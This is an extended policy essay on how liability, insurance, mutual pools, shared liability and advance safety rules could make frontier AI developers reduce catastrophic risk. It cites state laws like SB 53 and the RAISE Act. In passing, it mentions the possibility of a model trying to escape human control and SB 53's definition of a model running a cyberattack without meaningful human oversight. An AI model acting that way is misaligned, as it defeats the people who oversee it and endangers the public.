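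Schwarcz and Wolff expect each of these problems to be at least as bad for AI. Companies rarely publicize their AI failures, few insurers employ people who can assess a model, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Thousands of businesses also depend on the same few models, so one flaw could produce claims from all of them at once. Insurers normally survive large losses because most of their customers don't suffer one in the same year.

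The history of cyber insurance shows that insurers can run a profitable business for two decades without learning to reward safety. It's less clear how far the comparison extends to frontier developers. Cyber insurers cover many companies that use other people's software, and few of those policies would justify a thorough inspection. An insurer of frontier developers would have only a handful of customers, each able to cause an enormous loss.

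### When insurers do reduce harm

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies to Schwarcz and Wolff. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he finished the underlying research before he joined. He says that cyber insurers have begun to solve their information problem by continuously scanning customers' systems, and that they now agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also partly credits insurers' caution with making multi-factor authentication standard.

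Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread around the world, American cyber insurers' losses came to only 32.4% of their premiums. He blames the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems. If the surge in ransomware began in 2019, the pandemic can't be the whole explanation. He also acknowledges that an insurer can price its customers correctly as a group while knowing little about any one of them.

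Trout argues that crude premiums would still help, because they rise with the scale of a company's operations and so discourage excessive activity. But they discourage careful and careless developers alike. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $20 million for a careful developer's release and $200 million for a careless one's, but can't tell them apart. With equal numbers of each, it charges everyone $110 million. A careful developer that would earn $80 million from its release holds it back, while a careless one that would earn $150 million goes ahead. Crude pricing would slow the race that worries Trout, but partly by holding back careful developers.

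His main argument is about when insurers do better than this. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that cover for frequent, minor pollution does little good or makes companies more careless, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks has reduced harm. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers prevent losses better than general ones. Mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, have the best record, because the policyholders keep the money that safety saves.

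Competition can discourage insurers from making developers safer. If one insurer pays for safety research or makes a customer less risky, a rival can copy the research or win the customer with a lower price. A single insurer for the whole industry wouldn't have this problem. Trout also wants liability to be clear and strict, since an insurer that can defeat claims with good lawyers has less reason to prevent accidents.

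He thinks frontier AI could meet these conditions, because there are few developers and their possible losses are huge. He also thinks an insurer could correct some of the developers' bad incentives. Each developer is racing for market share and pays in full for safety research that its competitors can use. A disaster at one company would also damage the reputations of the others. An insurer that covered every developer would gain from research that made them all safer, and it would not be racing to release a product.

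This account of the incentives is persuasive, but the storage-tank evidence may not apply to AI. Inspectors know what a sound tank looks like, whereas nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a new model will try to escape human control. An insurer could therefore be highly motivated and still demand the wrong precautions.

Trout answers that insurers price uncertain risks fairly well once they have noticed them. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through Covid-19 without much trouble, while insurers of business interruption hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Insurers had also included terrorism in standard policies at no extra charge until the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion. He therefore wants insurers to rehearse AI disasters. Rehearsals might alert them to the risk of an engineered pandemic, which experts already discuss, but wouldn't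 help with a failure that nobody has imagined.

### The limit of about $20 billion

The largest policies that Trout found for airlines and nuclear operators were each worth a few billion dollars. Some companies hold several, and he estimates that a company could buy at most $20 billion of cover in total. He used that figure to test which developers could survive a large judgment. With that much cover, a $5 billion developer would have five times the resources to pay a judgment, but a $2 trillion company would have only 1% more.

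Insurers couldn't cover much more even if they pooled everything they have. In 2023, all American property and casualty insurers together held about $1.1 trillion in surplus, which they also need for hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

Insurance could make Weil's near-miss damages easier to collect. In the clinical trial example, a near miss that had only a one-in-ten chance of happening required a $20 billion award, which the $5 billion developer could pay if it had $20 billion of cover. But some states, including California and New York, don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, on the ground that the wrongdoer should feel the punishment. A legislature that adopted Weil's proposals would have to change that rule.

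Trout concludes that adding money isn't the main benefit of insurance for the big developers. He proposes requiring insurance only for frontier developers and only for specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and insurers couldn't exclude biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure. He would also bar developers from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent, because they would gain no independent inspector.

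In the table, a developer with $2 billion of accurately priced cover still takes only basic precautions. Trout's mandate would therefore have to work mainly through the insurer's power to refuse cover. A developer that can't legally operate without cover has to accept the insurer's conditions, regardless of how they affect its premium, so compulsory insurance resembles a licence issued by a private body.

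Someone would have to supply the insurance. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, but that few or none would go much beyond $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, which covers risks that no insurer wants to take on alone.

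The developers would own the mutual that inspected them, and they all want to release models quickly. Trout sees a related danger under negligence, where courts often judge a company's care by its industry's standards. A single insurer could limit claims by keeping those standards low across the industry. His plan therefore works best with strict liability, which Ramakrishnan opposes.

### The nuclear scheme

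Utilities in the 1950s mostly refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 resolved this by requiring operators to buy insurance, capping their liability, and having the government cover losses above the private insurance. Congress has since replaced most of the government coverage with money from the industry and extended the scheme to 2065.

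According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), private insurance covers the first $500 million of a reactor accident, and the owners of all large reactors share further costs equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, their share comes to about $15 billion. The law also allows a surcharge of up to 5%, which brings the total to roughly the $16.1 billion that the American Nuclear Society gives. Inflation adjustments have raised the total well above Henson's figure of $13 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond the current total, and Congress would decide what to do for the remaining victims.

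American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that insurance companies formed to sell the first layer, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants. Sites with poor ratings pay a surcharge, and Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the government regulator's assessments. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators set up a second inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and a mutual that insures only its members. The mutual uses the institute's inspections to set premiums.

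Trout also offers evidence that nuclear insurers understood the risk early. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government estimate was once in 20,000. In 1992, an analysis of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. This is impressive given how little data they had, but premiums also include a charge for uncertainty, so an insurer that was only being cautious would also appear to have judged the risk well if it turned out to be worse than officials thought.

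The nuclear industry's safety record is hard to credit to insurers alone. American Nuclear Insurers already covered Three Mile Island when the accident happened, and a federal regulator with the power to close plants has supervised the industry throughout. Trout grants both points, and thinks the industry improved most after the accident, when operators realized that one careless company could ruin them all.

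Trout would copy much of the scheme for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for a narrow set of catastrophes, and victims could sue nobody else. Insurers could then concentrate their money on a few developers, without holding some back for claims against cloud providers and business users. Liability would have a limit, which would lower premiums. Trout accepts that a limit can cause moral hazard, but expects little harm from a high one, because he thinks raising damages beyond a certain level would hardly make developers more careful.

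Weil's objection to Henson's version also applies here, because a cap excuses developers from the largest losses. The effect depends on the developer's assets. A cap at the nuclear level of $16 billion wouldn't affect a developer with $5 billion, which couldn't pay that much. A developer with $100 billion facing the same $200 billion catastrophe would buy the comprehensive precautions if it had to pay all it could. With a $16 billion cap, the advanced precautions would be cheapest, at a total of $130 million against $216 million for the comprehensive ones, and expected harm to the public would rise from $200 million to $1 billion. A $40 billion cap would avoid this, so Trout may be right about a high enough limit, but the nuclear limit would be too low in this case.

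The second layer gives the owner of a single reactor little reason to be careful, because the owner pays the same $158 million whether the accident happens at its own plant or at another company's. The risk of losing its reactor in a meltdown does give it a reason. An AI developer would not have the same reason to prevent its model from helping to start a pandemic, because its data centres would survive.

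CSIS raises a different objection to the nuclear comparison. Reactors are few and in known locations, and an accident happens at one of them, whereas AI models run inside tens of thousands of businesses, and a single defect could cause losses in all of them. This is a strong objection to a nuclear-style scheme for every business that uses AI. It is weaker against Trout's mandate, which would cover a few identifiable developers, though victims would still have to show whose model caused the harm.

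### Making developers pay for one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, even with insurance, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman takes the idea from state guaranty funds, through which surviving insurers help pay the claims of one that has failed. He hopes that developers who might have to pay for a rival's disaster would watch that rival closely, share safety tools and perhaps form a mutual insurer.

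Suppose the $5 billion developer has four large competitors, and shared liability would make them split the remaining $195 billion of a $200 billion catastrophe equally, at $48.75 billion each. If the small developer moved from basic to comprehensive precautions, the chance of disaster would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and each competitor's expected bill would fall by about $439 million. The change costs $190 million, so any one competitor would profit by paying for it alone. Without shared liability, none of them would have a financial stake in the small developer's precautions.

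The result holds only if there are few developers. With twenty competitors, each would save only about $88 million, and each would prefer to let the others pay. The competitors would also need to know what precautions the small developer was taking, which a company in a race has good reason to hide. The small developer's own incentive to take precautions wouldn't improve, because it would still have only $5 billion to lose.

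Friedman would give safer companies a smaller share of the bill. But his suggested formula uses computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models and its revenue from AI. All three measure size, so a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. Cyber insurers made the same mistake when they set premiums based on revenue.

The nuclear industry has already tried something similar. In 1975, Congress made reactor owners share losses above the first layer of insurance, but Trout notes that the owners created no effective body to police one another until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. He suspects that a payment due only after a disaster is easier to ignore than a yearly premium. Four years is a short trial, but most utilities then had regional monopolies, so they should have found it easier to cooperate than AI companies competing for the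 same customers.

Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from coordinating. But established developers could then set standards that a newcomer couldn't afford to meet. They would have a legitimate reason to be strict, because a newcomer with few assets could leave them with an enormous bill. A court would therefore find it hard to tell whether they were being prudent or keeping out a competitor.

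Shared liability would also give every developer a reason to help defeat the victims' claims. Something similar happened after Three Mile Island, when the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and the case began to reveal damaging facts about both. Other plant owners pressed the two sides to settle, and they abruptly did. Peer pressure can also work in the public's favour, though in one such case it relied on a federal regulator. The operators' institute leaked information about a badly run company to the regulator, and the company's top executives lost their jobs.

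Even with full cooperation, the developers might not have enough money. Investors would probably sell shares in every AI company after a catastrophe, so the developers would be poorest when they had to pay. They could still raise far more than $20 billion if companies as large as Microsoft and Alphabet were among them.

### What insurers were selling in 2026

Insurers have been withdrawing from AI risk. According to CSIS, The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions during the year. One proposed wording, from W.R. Berkley, would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An approved exclusion might go unused, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply the one it obtained.

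Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover it by accident. A July 2026 report from AIUC, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from cover they hadn't priced for that risk. Older policies are less likely to cover catastrophes. Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure exclusion would probably apply to the attack on the electricity company.

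The new policies that cover AI are small. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million, mainly for failures such as a chatbot's false answers. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, which would pay 0.15% of the cost of a $200 billion catastrophe. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered captive insurers. In January 2026, Trout wrote that insurers had no appetite for policies that expressly cover AI catastrophes, and these amounts give little reason to think that has changed.

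CSIS worries that exclusions will stop ordinary businesses from adopting AI, since many won't take on activities they can't insure. That would reduce the use of AI without making the models safer. A frontier developer that can't buy catastrophe coverage can go without it, because no law requires it to be insured.

Some precautions also make a model harder to insure. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. In a June 2026 analysis, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions leave insurers unable to judge what the strongest models can do. If the law required a developer to get an insurer's approval, the insurer could demand access before agreeing to cover the model.

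## The case for safety rules set in advance

An insurer that can refuse cover can impose safety conditions on a developer. A government could also impose them, by requiring tests, safeguards or a licence, and could punish violations before anyone was hurt. Without insurance, the $5 billion developer in the earlier examples buys only basic precautions against a $200 billion catastrophe, because it can lose no more than its $5 billion in assets. If the law required the comprehensive precautions, the developer would spend another $190 million, and expected harm to the public would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. This would work however few assets the developer had, and even if victims could never trace the harm to it.

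Safety rules set in advance would work only if the government chose the right precautions and checked that the developer had taken them. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four counts: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer may escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that society's choices between the two are broadly sensible, with liability mainly controlling everyday accidents and rules set in advance controlling many hazards to health and the environment.

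### What developers and regulators know

Someone cutting down a tree in their yard knows far better than any official whether it might hit the neighbour's garage. Liability uses that knowledge because it lets the person cutting the tree decide how careful to be. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), the regulator cannot tell companies apart and has to set one standard for all of them. Companies that pose less risk than average then take too much care, and those that pose more take too little.

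Suppose a second developer has the same assets and the same choice of precautions, but could do at most $2 billion of damage. Basic precautions are best for it, at a total cost to society of $30 million, and strict liability leads it to buy them. If a regulator requires comprehensive precautions from both developers, the total cost for the second rises by $172 million, to $202 million. But the rule saves society $1.61 billion on the first developer, so it is worth having unless developers like the second outnumber those like the first by more than nine to one.

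Frontier developers know more about their AI systems than any agency does, which favours liability. But Shavell's basic model assumes that companies know how much harm they might cause. Nobody yet understands the worst risks of frontier AI well, and fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate those risks.

Shavell also considered the case where the regulator knows something that companies do not. If companies underestimate the risk, regulation becomes more attractive, and if they overestimate it, liability alone may be enough. With AI, companies and regulators probably each hold part of the relevant knowledge. A developer can test what information about pathogens users can get from its model, while a government may know more about who is trying to obtain pathogens.

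### Payment, escape and the cost of enforcement

Shavell's second and third criteria favour regulating catastrophic AI risks, because the harm could exceed a company's assets or be hard to trace. He gives nuclear accidents and widespread exposure to asbestos as examples of such harms. In the electricity example, the developer leaves out a $10 million safeguard because victims have only a 10.5% chance of winning in court. A rule requiring the safeguard would reduce expected harm by $40 million, regardless of that chance.

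Rules can also cover harms for which tort law provides no claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of election interference, which may injure nobody and damage no property. A regulator could still require developers to take precautions against it.

Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors have to check companies that may never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) adds that courts can therefore examine conduct in more detail than regulators do. For frontier AI, though, the saving is small compared with the harm a catastrophe could do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American companies producing such systems at five to ten. If supervising them cost $100 million a year, it would pay for itself by cutting the annual chance of a $200 billion catastrophe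 by 0.05 percentage points, excluding the companies' compliance costs.

### Using liability and regulation together

A government can require a minimum level of care and also make companies pay for the harm they cause. Shavell illustrates this with companies that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If regulation were the only control, the best rule would make every company spend about $86 on care. The table shows how the best rule changes when companies are also liable.

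| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better if used alone | Best required spending if both apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86 |

In the first row, the rule affects only companies that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. The rest spend more than $70 anyway, to reduce what they might have to pay. In the last row, the threat of lawsuits is so weak that no company does more than the rule requires, so the rule has to be as strict as it would be without liability.

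AI catastrophes resemble the last row or are even worse, since the $5 billion developer could pay for only 2.5% of a $200 billion disaster, compared with at least 60% for the poorest companies in Shavell's example. A single patient's death after a wrong diagnosis is closer to the first row. So a minimal safety rule might be enough for ordinary injuries while barely reducing catastrophic risks.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, gave a different reason for combining liability with safety rules, which applies even if every victim sues and every company can pay. Under negligence, a company has to guess what a court will later consider reasonable care. In an earlier version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) explained that extra care saves a company money in two ways, by reducing the harm it may have to pay for and by improving its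 chance of winning in court. A company that is nearly certain of the legal standard takes too much care, because the second saving is large. A company that is very uncertain takes too little, because a little more care hardly changes its chance of winning.

In the opening example, one round of testing was best for society. Suppose the developer thinks a court is equally likely to require no testing or two rounds. If it does no testing, it has a 50% chance of being liable for $10 million of expected harm, which costs it $5 million on average. One round would cost $3 million plus half of the remaining $5 million of expected harm, or $5.5 million in total, and two rounds would cost $7 million. The developer therefore does no testing, although the court's requirement is right on average.

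A law requiring one round would prevent this, but the developer would also learn from it that no court will accept less. If the developer then expected the court to require two rounds, it would pay for both, even though the second costs more than it is worth. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that when negligence liability also applies, the safety rule should usually require less than the ideal level of care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed the argument by adding a mild assumption.

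The result depends on how a rule changes what companies expect from courts. If the developer thought a court would accept compliance as a defense half the time, one round of testing would cost it $5.5 million and two would still cost $7 million. A law requiring one round would then produce the right amount of testing.

Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with a very uncertain legal standard, and the standard for frontier AI is similarly uncertain today. Their model therefore suggests that AI developers will take too little care under negligence liability alone. But developers who fear hindsight bias in court could take too much care, and an extra safety rule would then make matters worse.

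### Weil's exchange with van der Merwe and colleagues

The argument over whether regulation or liability should lead took place in 2024 in Lawfare, a website on law and national security. In May, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that if the United States had to choose, it should probably choose regulation. Besides the problems of proof and payment, they worried that tort law develops slowly. Courts can clarify a developer's duties only when a case reaches judgment, and most viable claims settle before then.

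They still saw advantages in keeping tort law alongside regulation. A court can judge each case on its facts, while an agency has to keep rewriting its rules as the technology changes. Companies may also find it harder to influence many courts in different states than to influence one agency.

Weil replied in August that tort law should be the centrepiece. He argued that regulators must judge a system's risks before it fails and also estimate what each precaution costs and how much innovation it prevents, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. He thinks developers would follow most of the rules that are clearly worth their cost anyway if they expected to pay for the harm they caused.

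The point about timing is fair, but the developer also has to decide on precautions before anything has gone wrong, so waiting for a jury does not help it. The claim that developers would adopt the worthwhile precautions anyway is weaker. In the example, the comprehensive precautions are clearly worth their cost to society, yet the $5 billion developer refuses them even when it is certain to lose everything after a disaster. Weil's answer is near-miss damages, but these would require a change in the law and could be awarded only after a near miss had occurred.

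He also argues that fixed rules make companies adopt known precautions but give them no reason to look for better ones. Suppose the $5 billion developer has taken the comprehensive precautions, and a new monitoring technique would cut the remaining chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%, a reduction worth $100 million to the public. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to invent the technique, but it would save only $2.5 million in expected damages, while a developer with $100 billion in assets would save $50 million.

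Weil also argues that engineers know how to make nuclear reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so the only rule that could guarantee safety is a worldwide ban on systems above some level of capability. This is a good objection to detailed technical standards, but it is less persuasive against licensing, because an agency can refuse permission when nobody can show that a system is safe.

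Weil answers the criticism that courts are slow by proposing that legislatures settle the liability rules in advance, but his plan then depends on new legislation, as regulation does. Its advantage over regulation would come later, because a liability statute would not need a new technical standard for each generation of models.

Weil also claims that for any given reduction in risk, regulation would inhibit innovation at least as much as liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, show how regulation could inhibit it less. Courts make mistakes, and the resulting unpredictability discourages companies from entering a market or trying something new. Safety standards set in advance can encourage useful activity if complying with them reduces or removes a company's liability.

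### The limits Weil concedes

By Weil's own account, safety research is a public good, because one company's use of a discovery leaves no less for others and discoveries are hard to keep secret. If five developers each had $100 billion in assets and the same remaining risk, the monitoring technique would be worth $500 million to the public. But its inventor would still save only $50 million, so no developer would spend $60 million to find it. Weil suggests filling this gap with prizes, subsidies and philanthropy.

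If the first company to build a very powerful system takes most of the market, developers may still rush even if they have to pay for their own accidents. Weil says international agreements and exemptions from antitrust law may be needed to address this. Strict liability could also push development abroad, where American judgments are hard to enforce.

Liability has little influence on governments, which are often immune from suit and whose officials respond more to voters than to damages. If a government took over the leading laboratories, liability, Weil's main tool, would be much less effective. He notes that most regulation has the same problem. He also accepts that companies may be unable to keep out foreign intelligence services, however much they would have to pay for a theft. He thinks some security rules for frontier models, together with direct government help, may be justified.

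After these concessions, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both would use liability, public money and some regulation. They differ mainly on which of these should deal with the risk of a catastrophe caused by an American company. Shavell's second and third factors favour regulation for that risk, unless near-miss damages work as Weil hopes.

### Why Ramakrishnan changed his mind

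Ramakrishnan, one of Weil's opponents, moved closer to Weil's position in a Wall Street Journal article of 24 September 2024, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". He wrote that detailed government rules might be premature because the understanding of AI safety was still at an early stage and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He recommended building on tort law instead.

Ramakrishnan quotes this passage in his 2026 article and explains why he no longer agrees with it. He writes that understanding is still at an early stage, but dangerous capabilities "are now emerging". He thinks that as they emerge, it will become "increasingly untenable" to rely mainly on penalties and damages after harm occurs. He therefore wants the law to make developers reduce their risks as well as investigate them.

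Only one of Weil's two reasons for waiting has disappeared, so he could reply that regulators still do not know which precautions to require. Ramakrishnan's proposal partly avoids this difficulty, because a regulator can require a developer to find out how dangerous a model is without already knowing the answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this arguably the main task of frontier regulation for now. But an agency would need to know what works before ordering a developer to reduce a risk.

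### Regulating companies instead of models

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the most prominent American attempt to combine liability with rules set in advance. The bill would have required developers to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", including mass casualties and damage above $500 million, and to take reasonable care to prevent them. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue for damages. As amended, it covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a computing cost of at least $100 million.

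Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a threshold based on training computation covers the wrong models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by doing more computation after a user asked a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will also start to cover models no longer near the frontier.

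Measuring the computation is difficult too. A legislature would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. It would also have to decide whether to cover a more efficient successor that falls below the threshold but was designed by a model above it. States could answer these questions differently, and developers could adjust their methods to stay just under the threshold.

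"Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance", by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating AI companies rather than individual models. The rules could apply, for example, to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development. They could then cover dangers that can't be seen in any single model's properties, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree on this approach despite Ball's doubts about expanding liability. The paper leaves open how strict the rules should be, from disclosure requirements to supervision as close as that of nuclear power.

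The proposal would make it much easier to determine which companies the rules cover, since accountants already measure what companies spend. But a small company that cheaply copied a leading developer's methods might never reach the spending threshold, even if its model could help someone make a bioweapon. A government might therefore need a separate rule for unusually dangerous models from companies that spend little.

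### The state laws that followed

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told NBC News that the first had been "more of a liability-focused bill", while the second was "more focused on transparency". SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. These risks include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

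According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the law caps penalties at $1 million for major incidents, such as those that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For the developer in the electricity example, that is a tenth of the cost of the missing safeguard. Schwarcz and Wolff still welcome the change of approach, because mandatory reports would provide the data that cyber insurers lacked for two decades. The penalties are too small to deter a catastrophe, but companies may report more honestly if doing so does not expose them to a huge fine.

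New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

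These laws adopt part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that California and New York still define frontier models by training computation. But New York also uses a revenue threshold to account for company size. The European Union uses a lower computation threshold of 10²⁵ operations and lets officials add models below it based on their capabilities.

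None of this amounts to the regime Ramakrishnan wants. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), no American law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. Developers largely write their own frameworks, and ARI says each of the three leading companies has abandoned or worked around some of its safety commitments in the past two years.

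ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. This can stop a dangerous release, but a developer cannot plan its precautions around criteria it has not seen.

The executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organization, according to a 2026 article in Lawfare. All frontier developers would have to obey the organization's rules, and could appeal to the agency supervising it and then to a federal court. The organization would use the industry's superior knowledge, which regulators lack. That lack is the main weakness of ordinary regulation in Shavell's comparison. But the developers' influence over the organization could keep its rules weak, so the strength of the rules would depend largely on who governed the organization and how closely the agency supervised it.

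### How safety rules affect negligence suits

Safety rules can strengthen liability even when the fines for breaking them are small. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that if a company violates a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Compliance usually helps a defendant less. It is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still decide that the company should have done more, unless a legislature has created a safe harbour.

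Suppose a statute had required the safeguard in the electricity example. Victims could then easily show that leaving it out was careless, though they would still have to show that it would have stopped the attack. Without the statute, they had a 50% chance of proving both. If the statute raised that chance to 80%, their overall chance of winning would rise from 10.5% to 16.8%. The developer's expected liability would then be $10.1 million, just enough to make it buy the $10 million safeguard, which a $1 million fine alone could not do.

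Current state laws will help victims less, because they mostly regulate planning and disclosure. A developer that reports an incident late has broken the law, but the delay cannot have caused that incident. It might have contributed to a later one that a prompt report would have prevented.

A developer's failure to follow its own safety framework is more useful evidence. New York requires developers to implement their written protocols as well as publish them, so a developer that skips a promised test has arguably violated the statute. Its protocol also shows that it considered the test worthwhile. The definitions in the California and New York laws should also make it harder for a developer to argue that a model's criminal behaviour was unforeseeable.

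AI developers made voluntary safety commitments to the American and British governments, which may have held back from regulating partly because of them. Ramakrishnan argues that these commitments could help to justify a duty of care towards people whom an AI agent defrauds, even though negligence law usually does not cover purely financial losses. He acknowledges that this would extend existing doctrine.

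The more a developer promises, the more evidence victims have if it falls short, so its lawyers have a reason to keep its framework vague. Illinois's audits could counter this if auditors judge whether the promised precautions are adequate. If auditors check only whether the developer has kept its promises, developers with the vaguest frameworks will pass most easily.

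## The case for no new liability, or for less

Some critics of liability do not want audits or licences in its place. Some of them would leave existing tort law as it is, while others would stop the states from making AI rules for several years, or protect developers from lawsuits that victims can bring today.

Critics who support a federal ban on state AI rules can still disagree about how much to rely on the courts. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues that such a ban would leave no gap, because most AI harms are familiar problems in a new form that negligence and products liability already cover. Kevin Frazier also supported such a ban, but he thinks it is too early to rely heavily on tort law for AI.

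The claim that existing law is enough is reasonable when a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, but much weaker when a catastrophe causes more damage than the developer's assets could cover, or when nobody can trace it to a particular model.

### Frazier's moratorium and Weil's reply

In 2025, the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules into a budget bill. That June, Frazier argued in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* that society has not yet settled what it expects of AI and that nobody fully understands the technology, so judges without technical training could make rulings that shape its development. He also feared that developers would have to follow dozens of conflicting state laws, which would hurt small companies most.

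A month earlier, Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, had counted a thousand AI bills in just over four months. That number exaggerates the burden, since most bills never become law. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, pointed out that many of that year's state bills did little more than set up committees or clarify existing rules, though they still wanted Congress, not the states, to regulate AI models.

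Weil replied to Frazier the same month. He accepts that people disagree deeply about AI's dangers, but thinks this is a reason to use liability. A safety rule costs developers money from the day it takes effect, so legislators first have to agree that the danger justifies the cost, and a licensing agency has to decide which risks are acceptable. A court awarding compensation doesn't have to make either judgment, because it waits until someone is hurt and then measures the injury.

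Weil also thinks Frazier overstates the problem of conflicting state laws, because the basic elements of negligence are much the same everywhere and strict liability requires a company to pay for harm, not to follow particular rules. This is right about the paperwork of compliance, but states still differ on important questions, such as whether a gun maker is liable for a shooting or whether an insurer may pay punitive damages. A developer would need lawyers to estimate what it might owe in each state.

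One state's liability law also has much less effect on a developer than one state's safety rule. Rhode Island has about 0.3% of the American population. If only Rhode Island made developers pay, and harm fell evenly across the country, the round of testing in the opening example would spare the public $5 million of expected harm but save the developer only about $15,000 in expected liability. A state that banned the release of untested models could change what a developer does nationwide, because developers rarely build a separate model for one state. So Frazier's worry about fragmentation applies better to safety rules than to compensation. But because each state's liability law has so little effect, a few states acting alone could not make liability an effective deterrent.

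Weil says little about small companies in the reply. Legal advice and court costs are a greater burden for them than for large companies, but a legislature can exempt them. The Future of Life Institute's bill does this with a training-computation threshold, and New York's safety law does it with a revenue threshold.

Weil warned that the moratorium would replace the states' new rules with "no accountability at all". That was an overstatement, because the moratorium exempted general laws that treat AI and other technology alike, as Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Ordinary negligence suits would probably have continued. The moratorium would more likely have blocked the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, because that bill has special rules for AI. For example, some torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and the bill would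 let a court presume that an AI system had the state of mind it would infer from the same conduct in a person, though the developer could try to rebut the presumption.

Weil accepts that federal liability rules might be better than state ones. He disagrees with Frazier mainly about what should happen in the years before Congress acts, and he doubts that it would act soon.

The Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium's supporters then tried to add one to the annual defence bill, but the Institute for Law & AI thought they were unlikely to succeed. Six months after President Trump warned the states not to regulate AI, Illinois and others were increasingly doing so, according to Levy (2026) in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but Illinois, other states forge ahead*.

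### Doubts about the catastrophe itself

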